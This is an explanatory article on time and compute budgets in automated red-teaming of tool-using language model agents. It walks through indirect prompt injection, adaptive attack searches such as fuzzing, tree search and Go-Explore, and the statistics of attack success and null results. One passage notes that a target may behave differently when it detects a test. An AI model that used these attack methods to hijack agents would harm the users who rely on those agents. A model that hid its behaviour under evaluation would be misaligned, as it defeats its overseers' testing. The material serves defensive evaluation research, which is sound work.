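# Time and compute budgets in automated red-teaming of tool-using language model agents

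## Tool-using agents, automated attacks and the units of a search budget

In automated red-teaming, a program attacks a system to find its weaknesses so that the system can be better protected. Here the systems are tool-using agents, which are language models that can call software tools, such as an email account, a file store or a browser, and act on what the tools return. The program searches for text that makes an agent do something its user never asked for when the agent reads it in an email or on a web page. Each search has a budget, such as a set number of minutes, tries or dollars, and stops when it reaches that limit, whether or not it has found anything. The budget affects how many weaknesses the search finds and how reassuring it is when a search finds none. Researchers state budgets in half a dozen units that are hard to convert into one another.

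### How planted text redirects an agent

Most agents work in a cycle known as ReAct, for reasoning and acting. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this cycle. The model receives a system message that lists its tools, followed by the user's task. It then writes out a thought, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or reaches a step limit. At each step, the surrounding software joins the system message, the user's request and all the tool results into one string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Only special markers in that string show where the user's words end and a tool's output begins, because the model's architecture does not separate them.

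An attacker therefore only needs to be able to write something the agent will read. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in such content to make the agent act against its user's wishes. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early collection of test cases, gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain dentist has good reviews. The agent calls a tool that fetches the reviews, one of which is an instruction, posted by the attacker, to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the booking tool and fails if it only answers the user.

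Jailbreaks differ from indirect injections, though people often confuse them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and types prompts designed to extract content that the developer trained the model to withhold. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the action may be ordinary, such as booking an appointment or sending an email, except that the wrong person asked for it. Injections are also harder to pull off, because they have to produce a working tool call with the right arguments rather than just certain text. Hofer and colleagues give this as one reason their best attack succeeded in only about 45% of trials on a small open model, when jailbreak papers often report more than 80%. For the same reason, figures from chat jailbreaks are weak evidence about agents.

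### The standard test environment

Most of this research now uses *AgentDojo*, an environment built by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, each with tools and data that the tools can read and change. A user task is a legitimate request, such as summarising the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a given account. Each scenario pairs a user task with an injection task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, attacked a version with 949 scenarios and called AgentDojo the "de-facto standard" of the research literature. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also reports tests on an extended version of AgentDojo.

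Ordinary code checks whether an attack worked by inspecting the simulated data afterwards, for example to see whether an email was sent or money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to using another language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

### The search loop

AgentDojo came with hand-written attacks. An automated search instead generates and tests attacks in a loop. An attacker model, also a language model, proposes a candidate text. The program inserts the text into an email or web page in the test environment and runs the target, the agent under attack, through the whole user task. A scorer then rates the result. Depending on the rating, the program keeps, revises or drops the candidate, then repeats the loop until it reaches its limit.

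Two systems use adaptive search, in which each attempt uses the results of earlier ones. *AGENTFUZZER* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest form, borrowed from software testing, where "fuzzing" means running a program on many altered inputs. It picks a promising text from a pool, has a helper model reword it or merge it with another, and tries the result on a batch of tasks. The new text then joins the pool with a score equal to the share of tasks on which the attack succeeds, plus a bonus for tasks on which no earlier text had succeeded. Hofer and colleagues used a tree search called TAP. The attacker model receives the target's reply, its tool calls and a score for each earlier attempt, and writes three variants of each surviving candidate. The program keeps the best eight and repeats the process.

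A search can use one scorer to guide it and a different check to count successes. In the tree search, a language model scored attacks from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no result gives the attacker model very little information when nearly every attack fails. These scores tended to be too high. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks that the scorer rated as successes passed AgentDojo's own check.

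The number of attempts also depends on the stopping rule. By default, Damianakis and Psounis stop work on a scenario at the first success. Their largest search on AgentDojo allowed 529 attempts in each of 946 scenarios, or about 500,000 in total, but used about 305,000. A stated budget is often a maximum of this kind and can differ from the amount actually used.

### What counts as success

Papers use different denominators to calculate "attack success rate". It can be the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which the attack works. Zhan and colleagues report one rate over all of an agent's outputs and another that excludes garbled ones. This choice can make an agent that often produces garbled outputs look more or less vulnerable.

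Success within *k* attempts is more exact. For *n* scenarios, let *f* be the number of the first successful attempt in a scenario, counted as infinite if none succeeds. Then

success within *k* attempts = (number of scenarios with *f* ≤ *k*) / *n*.

The share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds can only stay level or rise as *k* grows, so it means little unless *k* is reported. The per-attempt success rate doesn't tend to rise with *k*. Hofer and colleagues ran four separate searches and tested every resulting text six times. When they attacked GPT-5 with texts meant to work across many tasks, 4.7% of the trials succeeded, but 30% of the scenarios had at least one success.

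An attempt may also be a new text or a repeat of an old one. CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times without changing it, and average success rose from 57% on a single try to 80% because a language model's responses vary between tries. In an adaptive search, the gain from further attempts comes partly from this variation and partly from improvements to the text.

### Six ways to state a budget

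Wall-clock time is the easiest unit to report but the hardest to compare across studies, because it depends on the hardware, how many searches run in parallel and how quickly external servers respond. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran 120 trials on GPT-4o-mini in under five minutes, while the same 120 on Claude Haiku 4.5 took about 14 minutes because of the provider's response times. Damianakis and Psounis report a larger gap between two attack methods in their tests on the newer Haiku 5.5. One method made 6,100 attempts in 53 hours and the other made 9,700 in 1.9 hours, though the 1.9 hours exclude the time spent writing the attacks, which that method does entirely in advance.

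Counting attempts on the target gives a measure that does not depend on the machine, and each attempt is clearly defined as one candidate and one full run of the agent. But the count leaves out the computation between attempts. In Damianakis and Psounis' AgentDojo tests against an open model, their own method generated about 500 tokens per attempt, while a rival that reasons at length before it writes generated roughly 11,500. Their main comparison therefore gives every method equal compute and lets the number of attempts differ. The count also depends on which failures are included. Damianakis and Psounis charge a network error to the budget but not a draft too malformed to use. It also depends on how many tasks each candidate is tried on. Wang and colleagues' budget on AgentDojo was ten rounds of three new texts, but each text went through a whole sample of tasks, so the agent ran more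 than 30 times.

Token counts reflect the work done more closely. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which covers only chat jailbreaks, re-implemented published attacks and found that two with high success rates used far more tokens per query than others with competitive results. But totals are hard to compare, because models split text into tokens differently, output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, and a total may cover the target, the attacker model, the scorer or some mixture. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) recounts every method with one tokenizer and one price list, but it includes only the model that writes the final attacks and leaves out the models that analyse failures and choose strategies.

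Money gives these budgets a common unit, but the amounts depend on prices. Rashidi's 120 trials cost 2.5 cents on GPT-4o-mini and 28.4 cents on Claude Haiku. Subscriptions make costs even harder to compare. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that preparing its attack system cost about $20 out of pocket, excluding attacker-model use worth about $115 under a subscription plan.

Independent runs are complete searches from a fresh start, each with its own random seed. Comparing them shows how much a result depends on luck, but the number of runs does not measure how large each one is. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, one run of the tree search could try roughly a hundred candidates. One run of the rival method, which uses the target's gradients to swap individual tokens, scored 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, or 204,800 in total, without running a full agent task for each one.

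Finally, some attacks use compute before the first counted attempt. Some attacker models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they practise on a target and get a reward for each success. *Agent Against Agent* gives 10,000 practice queries as a typical figure, which can cost more than $100 on a model like GPT-5. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) let their trained attacker write ten candidates per test case. Counting only those ten would make the attack appear to need very little compute. Omitting training compute can also change a ranking. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested two trained attackers first with a matched training budget and then with the full training their inventors had prescribed, and both did better with the full training against nearly every defence.

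### The target's own step limit

These units measure the search budget, which limits how many times the attacker may try. Papers sometimes also use "budget" for a separate limit on how many steps the target agent may take within one task, which caps the time and compute a single attempt can use.

Rashidi varied only the turn limit, testing GPT-4o-mini in 20 scenarios, each with a fixed planted text and no search. When the text was in the first tool's output, the attack worked in 12 scenarios with a limit of three turns, 12 with a limit of five and 13 with a limit of seven. It worked in 4 scenarios when the text was in the second tool's output and in 2 when it was in the third's, and these counts were the same under all three limits.

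Raising the turn cap had no detectable effect because every task needed three tools at most and the agent often stopped after one, so the extra turns went unused. With 20 scenarios per condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also provides no evidence about longer searches or about agents on long assignments, where a higher cap might let the agent reach a poisoned document it would otherwise never open.

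### One campaign in every unit

In an invented example, a security team tests an email agent in 20 scenarios, with three random seeds for each, and starts all 60 searches at the same moment. In each search, the attacker model makes ten attempts, continuing even after one succeeds. An attempt takes one minute, from writing the text to scoring the result. The target uses 8,000 tokens per attempt, at $2 per million, and the attacker model and scorer together use 2,000, at $5 per million.

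| Unit | Figure | What the figure hides |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 10 minutes | One search after another would take 10 hours |
| Attempts in total | 600 | Only 10 per scenario in each run |
| Independent runs | 3 | How many attempts each run made |
| Tokens | 6 million | Four-fifths of them belong to the target |
| Money | $15.60 | Another provider's prices could multiply it |
| Prior training | None | Practice on 10,000 target runs would add $160 |

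If the agent can take up to 15 steps per task, the 600 attempts could involve up to 9,000 steps, a number that is not in the table.

Suppose that 18 of the 600 attempts succeed, spread over five scenarios, and that the first run alone breaks three of those scenarios. The attack success rate per attempt is 3%. The share of scenarios broken within ten attempts, judged by the first run, is 15%, and over all 30 attempts per scenario it is 25%. The team could truthfully report either "3% over 600 attempts" or "a quarter of scenarios broken in ten minutes".

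## What probability says about longer searches and searches that find nothing

In the last example, 3% of the team's attempts succeeded, and 15% of scenarios broke within ten attempts and 25% within thirty. If every attempt had a 3% chance of success, ten attempts would break about 26% of scenarios and thirty would break about 60%. The team's figures are lower because its 18 successes came from only five scenarios, so many of them were on scenarios that had already been broken. The benefit of a longer search depends largely on how unevenly the chance of success is spread across scenarios. This spread also affects the value of a null result, a search that ends without a success.

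### Equal chances

In the simplest model, every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened before. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 1%, this gives about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and nearly 100% after 1,000. A plot of such values against the budget is called a discovery curve. This one flattens as it rises because a new attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed.

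### Chances that differ between scenarios

Real scenarios vary in difficulty. An agent might readily accept a planted request to add a calendar entry and almost never accept one to wire money abroad. A common model lets *p* vary across scenarios according to a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a small α puts *p* close to zero in many scenarios. Its density is *p*ᵅ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵝ⁻¹ divided by the Beta function B(α, β), the constant that makes the density integrate to 1.

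A scenario with chance *p* remains unbroken after *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging over all scenarios gives

share still unbroken = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ *p*ᵅ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵝ⁻¹ d*p* / B(α, β).

The two powers of (1 − *p*) combine, which turns the integral into another Beta function with β + *k* in place of β. Therefore

success within *k* attempts = 1 − B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β).

When α = 1, the unbroken share simplifies to β/(β + *k*). With β = 99, the average chance is again 1%. After 100 attempts the unbroken share is 99/199, so about 50% of scenarios have broken, and after 1,000 attempts it is 99/1,099, so 91% have. With a constant chance of 1%, 63% of scenarios had broken after 100 attempts and nearly 100% after 1,000.

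The two models give the same chance of success on the first attempt but differ after that, because the easy scenarios break early and leave the hard ones. After *k* failures in a scenario, the best estimate of the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(100 + *k*), which is 1% at the start, 0.5% after 100 failures and 0.09% after 1,000. Breaking 95% of scenarios takes 1,881 attempts, compared with 299 under the constant-chance model. A team that puts its average success rate into the constant-chance formula will overestimate how many more scenarios a longer search will break.

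Estimating each scenario separately leads to the opposite mistake. If every attack on a scenario failed in 100 attempts, its observed success rate is zero, and a forecast based on that rate predicts that no attack will ever succeed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by trying to predict success within 1,000 attempts from the first 100. They studied chat jailbreaks, not attacks on agents, so their equivalent of a scenario is a harmful request. They used 159 requests, three attack methods, two target models and two automatic judges.

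Feng and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution by choosing the α and β that made the observed success counts most likely. To forecast success at a larger budget *N*, they started from the success rate measured at *n* attempts and multiplied the share still unbroken at that point by (*n*/*N*)ᵅ. These forecasts missed by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for forecasts from the separate rates. In one combination, the true success rate was 92.6%, the Beta forecast was 89.4%, and the forecast from the separate rates was 77.2%.

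Using 40 requests instead of 159 also raised the average forecast error from 1.7 points to 2.9. A test with 20 scenarios, like the one in the example, would give an even less reliable forecast.

The same experiments showed that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes letters in a request did worse than a trained attacker model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

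### Scenarios that never break

In the Beta model every scenario breaks eventually, because no chance is exactly zero. Some real scenarios may be impossible to break, for example because the agent lacks the tool that the attack needs. If a share π of scenarios can never break, the formula becomes

success within *k* attempts = (1 − π) × [1 − B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β)].

As *k* grows, the bracketed term approaches 1 and the curve levels off at 1 − π. With π = 30%, the search can break at most 70% of scenarios, however large the budget. The table compares four invented cases.

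| Chances of success across scenarios | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% everywhere | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| The same Beta, but 30% never break | 0.7% | 6.4% | 35% | 64% | 69% |
| Beta, α = 0.5, β = 72.5, all can break | 0.7% | 6.3% | 35% | 74% | 92% |

The last two rows are almost identical up to 100 attempts, so a team that stopped there could not tell whether nearly a third of its scenarios were safe or whether a more persistent attacker would succeed in almost all of them.

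A plateau can also come from the way researchers count successes. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent chat models randomly altered versions of each harmful request until an automatic classifier reported a success. On two models, the success rate seemed to level off as the number of attempts grew. But human reviewers had rejected some of the reported successes, and those requests counted as failures even though the search had stopped early. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the apparent limit was misleading.

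### The dispute over a power law

The same 2024 paper made an influential claim about the shape of the curve. For *N* attempts, it proposed

−log(success within *N* attempts) = *a* / *N*ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Once most requests have broken, the left side is close to the share still unbroken. The claim then means that each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same factor, 10ᵇ. This is a power law, and it would make forecasting simple. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text attacks. It consistently gave figures that were too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

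The result was puzzling because the chance that any single request remains unbroken after *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is its chance of being broken on each attempt. This falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the result by differences in *p* between requests. After *k* attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, so the average curve depends on how many requests have an extremely small *p*.

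*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law by assuming that the density of *p* near zero behaves like *c* × *p*ᵅ⁻¹, for some constant *c*. The Beta distribution has this shape near zero. Substituting *z* = *pk* turns (1 − *p*)ᵏ into (1 − *z*/*k*)ᵏ, which approaches e⁻ᶻ for large *k*. The unbroken share then approaches *c*Γ(α)/*k*ᵅ, where Γ is the gamma function, so the power law has exponent α. A tenfold increase in attempts eventually divides the unbroken share by ten if α = 1, but only by about three if α = 0.5.

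Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this shape near zero. That explains an exception in the 2024 data. Every request succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests, and the success rate rose faster than any power law. But the explanation depends on the requests that are hardest to measure, because after 1,000 attempts a request with a one-in-a-million chance of success looks the same as one that can never succeed.

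Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is constant. In tests of 400 harmful requests on small open language models, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli's statistical model gives *p* a roughly log-normal spread, which has fewer requests with an extremely small *p* than a Beta distribution does. With data from up to 100 altered versions of each request, this model predicted the share of requests still unbroken at larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta forecast was off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on the other. A simple power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20 across the judging methods tried.

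Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had earlier reported that the power law changes to exponential improvement at large budgets. Biroli attributes this change to the finite size of the test set rather than to the target. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest request, the average curve follows that one request, and success on a single request always improves exponentially.

Most of Biroli's experiments add random noise inside the model, which an outside attacker cannot do, although a check with altered characters gave broadly similar results. The results also depend on the judge. In a human audit, only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge were really harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter one. The forecasts held up under both judges, but the level of the curve differed.

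A second 2026 paper, *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues), found a case that a Beta distribution fits badly. The researchers made 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests against defended chat models, then fitted a Beta distribution plus a share of requests that never break. The fitted curve underestimated success at 100 attempts on all three models, giving 55.3% against a measured 67.0%, 18.9% against 22.0%, and 9.3% against 15.0%. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt while many others broke rarely, and one Beta curve could not represent both groups. Because the curve fitted the existing data poorly, the researchers declined to forecast beyond 100 attempts.

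This is a weaker objection to Feng and colleagues' forecasts than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues used a different fitting method, and a forecast that starts from the measured success rate at 100 attempts must match the data at that point, though it could still be wrong at larger budgets. All these papers accept that differences between requests make the average success rate rise more slowly, but they disagree about how many requests have a success probability close to zero. Forecasting to ten times the tested budget has worked reasonably well on some chat jailbreaks, but the choice of curve matters much more at a hundred times. None of these studies tested agents, and a later section gives measured curves for them.

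For budgets smaller than the one tested, a team needs no fitted curve. If *h* of *M* independent attempts on a scenario succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes a success is

1 − C(*M* − *h*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*),

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *M*. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, for example, a budget of 10 would have found one about 19% of the time. Averaging this over scenarios gives the whole discovery curve up to *M*.

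### More successes without new kinds of vulnerability

A discovery curve can also count distinct kinds of vulnerability, and this count behaves differently from a count of successes. Suppose an agent has three weaknesses. On any attempt, the search exploits the first with a chance of 5%, the second with 1% and the third with 0.1%, and never more than one at a time. The expected results are:

| Attempts | Successes | Kinds found |
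|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 610 | 3.0 |

Successes grow in proportion to the number of attempts, because the search can exploit the same weakness repeatedly. If only three kinds of weakness exist, the number of kinds found cannot exceed three. In general, if *pᵢ* is the chance that an attempt hits kind *i*, the expected number of successes after *n* attempts is *n* times the sum of the *pᵢ*, while the expected number of kinds found is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. A total of 610 successes could therefore come from three kinds of weakness or several hundred.

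In real tests the total number of kinds is unknown. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, approached the same difficulty in software fuzzing by borrowing methods from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. One is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. It uses only the kinds seen exactly once:

chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *s*,

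where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *s* is the number of successes so far.

Suppose a search produces 40 successes of five kinds, seen 25, 9, 4, 1 and 1 times. Two kinds appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next success is of a new kind is 2/40, or 5%. If the search took 800 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is 2/800, or 0.25%. At that rate, finding a new kind would take about 400 more attempts. A team could compare the time and compute those attempts need with the value of finding a new kind.

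The estimate is based on an exact identity, which *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, states for independent draws. If each draw has probability *pᵢ* of being kind *i*, the chance of seeing kind *i* exactly once in *n* + 1 draws is (*n* + 1)*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Dividing by *n* + 1 gives *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, the chance that kind *i* is absent from the first *n* draws and appears on the next. Summing over all kinds shows that the expected share of the *n* + 1 draws belonging to kinds seen once equals the expected chance that the next draw after the first *n* is a new kind. The practical formula uses *n* draws in place of *n* + 1, which makes little difference in a large sample.

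The estimate depends on how the team sorts its successes. If every different wording counts as a new kind, almost every kind appears only once and the estimate stays near 100%. It quickly drops to zero if all successful injections count as one kind. Even when the estimate is zero, there may be very rare kinds that the search hasn't found.

Böhme applied the same idea to searches that find no vulnerability. A fuzzer can classify ordinary program behaviour, for instance by the path each input takes through the code. Any input that would expose an error must belong to a combination of path and outcome that the search has not yet produced. The estimated chance of a new kind of behaviour is therefore an estimated upper limit on the chance of finding an error. A comparable test of an agent would need a sensible way to classify its behaviour, perhaps by its sequence of tool calls.

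### What a null result rules out

When a search finds nothing and records only successes and failures, the simplest calculation is the rule of three. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. Zero successes in 150 attempts is therefore consistent with rates up to about 2%. If the rate were 2%, about one in twenty searches of this size would still find nothing.

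A 2% success rate can be serious for an agent that reads untrusted messages all day. If an attacker could send 100 emails, each with an independent 2% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possible rates of harm, such as an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result under the first rate divided by its chance under the second. For no harms in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, it is

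[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean the result gave no evidence. A model with the elevated rate would pass such a test without causing harm 59% of the time. After seeing that result, someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to about 44%.

The same clean result is much stronger evidence when the harm is common. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio falls to about 0.07, which reduces even odds to about 1 to 14. Kaur uses this contrast to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. Benchmarks can give good evidence about frequent failures but almost none about very rare ones.

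Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. Suppose an elevated rate of harm is twice the acceptable rate. Halving the odds that the rate is elevated then takes 138 independent prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 1,386 if it is 0.1%, and almost 139,000 if it is 0.001%. The required number grows in inverse proportion to the rate of harm, so for a rare enough harm it exceeds any fixed testing budget.

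These calculations also treat the prompts as independent, but many test sets contain groups of similar prompts that tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 150 attempts count as roughly 79 independent ones, and the rule of three gives nearly 4% instead of 2%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends modelling the groups directly when they matter.

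No sample size makes up for attacks that the search never tries. If an attacker model writes only in English, a million failed attempts provide little evidence about attacks in other languages, unless there is separate evidence that the agent handles both alike.

### Searches that build on earlier attempts

Adaptive searches depart further from independence, because the chance of success changes as the search proceeds. If *pⱼ* is the chance on attempt *j* after all the earlier attempts have failed, then

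success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₖ*).

Each attempt's chance of success can rise as the attacker model improves its text. If the chance climbs steadily from 0.1% to 5% over 100 attempts, the search succeeds more than 90% of the time, whereas a constant 0.1% would give less than 10%. The chance can also fall if the search keeps revising a poor idea. The overall curve does not show which is happening, because improvement within scenarios makes it rise faster while the loss of easy scenarios makes it rise more slowly. Biroli explicitly excludes such iterative attacks from the log-normal model.

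Even attempts that look independent may not be. Zhang and colleagues found that in one part of their experiment, the attack text was fixed and the target's settings made it give nearly the same answer every time, so the 100 attempts were close to one attempt repeated 100 times. They changed the settings, reran the experiment and recommended counting the target's distinct responses.

Böhme found that some estimates remain reasonably accurate even when a search adapts somewhat to its earlier results. The methods in *STADS* strictly require the chance of each kind to stay roughly constant, but popular fuzzers favour inputs that have already led to new discoveries. In tests on six programs, which took more than eight months of computing time in total, the estimates improved as the search went on. New discoveries became rarer over time, so the fuzzer's behaviour changed less. These tests do not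 show whether the same holds for an attacker model that rewrites whole messages.

When searches find nothing, Kaur proposes counting each independent run of an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. Suppose ten separate runs of 100 attempts each find nothing. Counting these as 1,000 independent attempts would suggest a success rate below 0.3% per attempt, while counting them as ten trials leaves open a chance of up to 26% that another complete run would succeed.

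This might suggest that adaptive searches give little evidence, since each costs so much and counts only once. Kaur's reply is that a single trial can be very informative if the search reliably separates vulnerable systems from acceptable ones. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a run succeeds against a vulnerable target and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio after *n* empty runs is

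[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

In Kaur's illustration, a search with *q*₁ = 90% and *q*₀ = 10% gives a ratio of 1/9 after one empty run. A fixed set testing a failure rate of 0.1% against 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If *q*₀ is 85% instead, the ratio after one empty run is only 2/3, although the search is just as successful against vulnerable targets. If both are 90%, the null result provides no evidence, so a high attack success rate is not enough to make a null result convincing.

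The two chances are hard to measure. Estimating *q*₁ requires a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that developers often build such systems but rarely report how often their searches succeed against them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because someone must first decide what counts as acceptable and then find an example. The target may also behave differently when it detects a test, which would make a *q*₁ measured on another system too high. Kaur leaves open how well adaptive searches perform when the harm is very rare.

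The formula also shows when a longer run makes a null result more convincing. Suppose that extending each run from 10 attempts to 100 raises *q*₁ from 30% to 80% and *q*₀ from 2% to 10%. The likelihood ratio from one empty run then falls from 0.71 to 0.22, which makes the null result stronger evidence. But if the longer search breaks 75% of acceptable targets instead of 10%, the ratio is 0.80, and a null result is weaker evidence than one from the short search.

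## The experiment that lengthened running time and found almost nothing

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports three automated searches, lasting 20, 60 and 150 seconds, against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The longest search produced one finding, meaning an episode that set off an automatic detector, and the other two produced none. No search produced a verified attack. The researchers attributed these results to the model's refusals and advised security teams to invest in better strategies instead of longer runs. Their records give weak support for that advice, mainly because the agent made no tool calls in the two shorter runs.

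### A search method borrowed from video games

The search used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for video games that rarely award points. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier learning programs failed at such games because they lost track of promising places they had already reached, and because their random exploratory moves kept them from getting back there.

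Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the game states it has visited. It repeatedly picks a state from the archive, returns to it exactly (usually by reloading a saved copy of the game), and only then tries random moves. It adds any new states it finds to the archive. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the algorithm, compares this to turning on the lights in one room of a house, then in the adjacent rooms, until the whole house is lit. On the Atari game Pitfall, where earlier programs had scored no points under standard test conditions, the algorithm beat the average human score.

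A game has too many states to store individually, so the program groups similar ones into cells and counts a state as new only if its cell is new. For Atari games, Ecoffet and colleagues grouped screens that looked alike when shrunk to a coarse image. The search wastes effort on trivial differences if every screen gets its own cell, but exploration stops if all screens share one, because nothing counts as new.

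### Adapting it to attack an agent

In the version by Bhatt and colleagues, a state is a point in the agent's session. The program picks a saved state, favouring those it has visited less, and restores a snapshot of the environment. It then tries up to 12 variations on the actions that led there and can build chains up to six steps deep.

The program computes a signature for each state to decide whether the state is new. The "tools-only" signature contains only the names of the tools the agent has called. The "full-intent" signature adds the tools' arguments and outputs and the last three messages. Without these additions, different requests that the agent refuses would have the same signature.

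The agent could read, write and delete files, run shell commands, read and send email, search and browse the web, and make web requests. The paper gives the number of tools as 12 but lists ten. Before each search, the researchers placed files in the environment with instructions to do things such as run a command or delete secret files. These instructions stayed fixed while the program varied the messages it sent to the agent in the user's place, looking for requests that would lead the agent to open a planted file and obey it. In the searches described earlier, an attacker model rewrote the planted text while the user's task stayed the same.

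Some runs added a guardrail, a filter that scans user messages and tool outputs for words typical of injections. When it finds a match, it blocks the whole turn and the agent receives a refusal message.

A finding counted as a verified attack if text from an untrusted source contained injection phrases, a dangerous operation followed immediately, and the operation succeeded. Between 70% and 90% of findings failed this test. Passing it shows that the operation followed the injected text, but not that the text caused it. Some of the program's own messages asked the agent to delete a secret or run a command, so an agent that did so after reading a planted file may have been obeying its user. Replaying the episode without the planted instruction would show whether the instruction was the cause, but the paper reports no such check.

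### What the tool-call counts show

A single ledger lists all 28 of the study's runs. The table shows the runtime experiment alongside several other runs of similar length, all with the same random seed.

| Search | Seconds | Tool calls | Findings | Verified attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, no guardrail | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General, no guardrail | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General, no guardrail | 150 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
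| General, with guardrail | 150 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Tools-only signature, with guardrail | 150 | 411 | 10 | 6 |
| Simple agent | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enhanced agent | 180 | 90 | 26 | 5 |

Bhatt and colleagues wrote of the first three rows that "longer runtime merely produces more refusals, not discoveries". But the agent called no tools in the 20-second and 60-second runs, so it opened no files and never saw a planted instruction. In the 150-second run it had at most two chances to see one, so the three runs barely tested indirect prompt injection.

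Rashidi, also testing GPT-4o-mini, separates two kinds of failed attack that the Go-Explore study does not distinguish. A failure counted as "resistance" if the agent reached the planted text and ignored it, and as "non-encounter" if the agent finished before reaching it. When the text was in the first tool's output, the agent reached it in 18 of 20 trials and ignored it in only six. When the text was in the second tool's output, 13 of 20 trials were non-encounters. The scenarios and planted texts differed from those in the Go-Explore study, so the rates do not carry over, but they make robust resistance an unlikely explanation for the empty searches.

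Refusals could still explain the missing tool calls, since GPT-4o-mini may have declined each message before using any tool. The strongest evidence is that gpt-oss-20b, an open model with less safety training, yielded 132 to 144 attacks, according to a remark among the study's limitations. The researchers excluded those runs and don't give their length or settings, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

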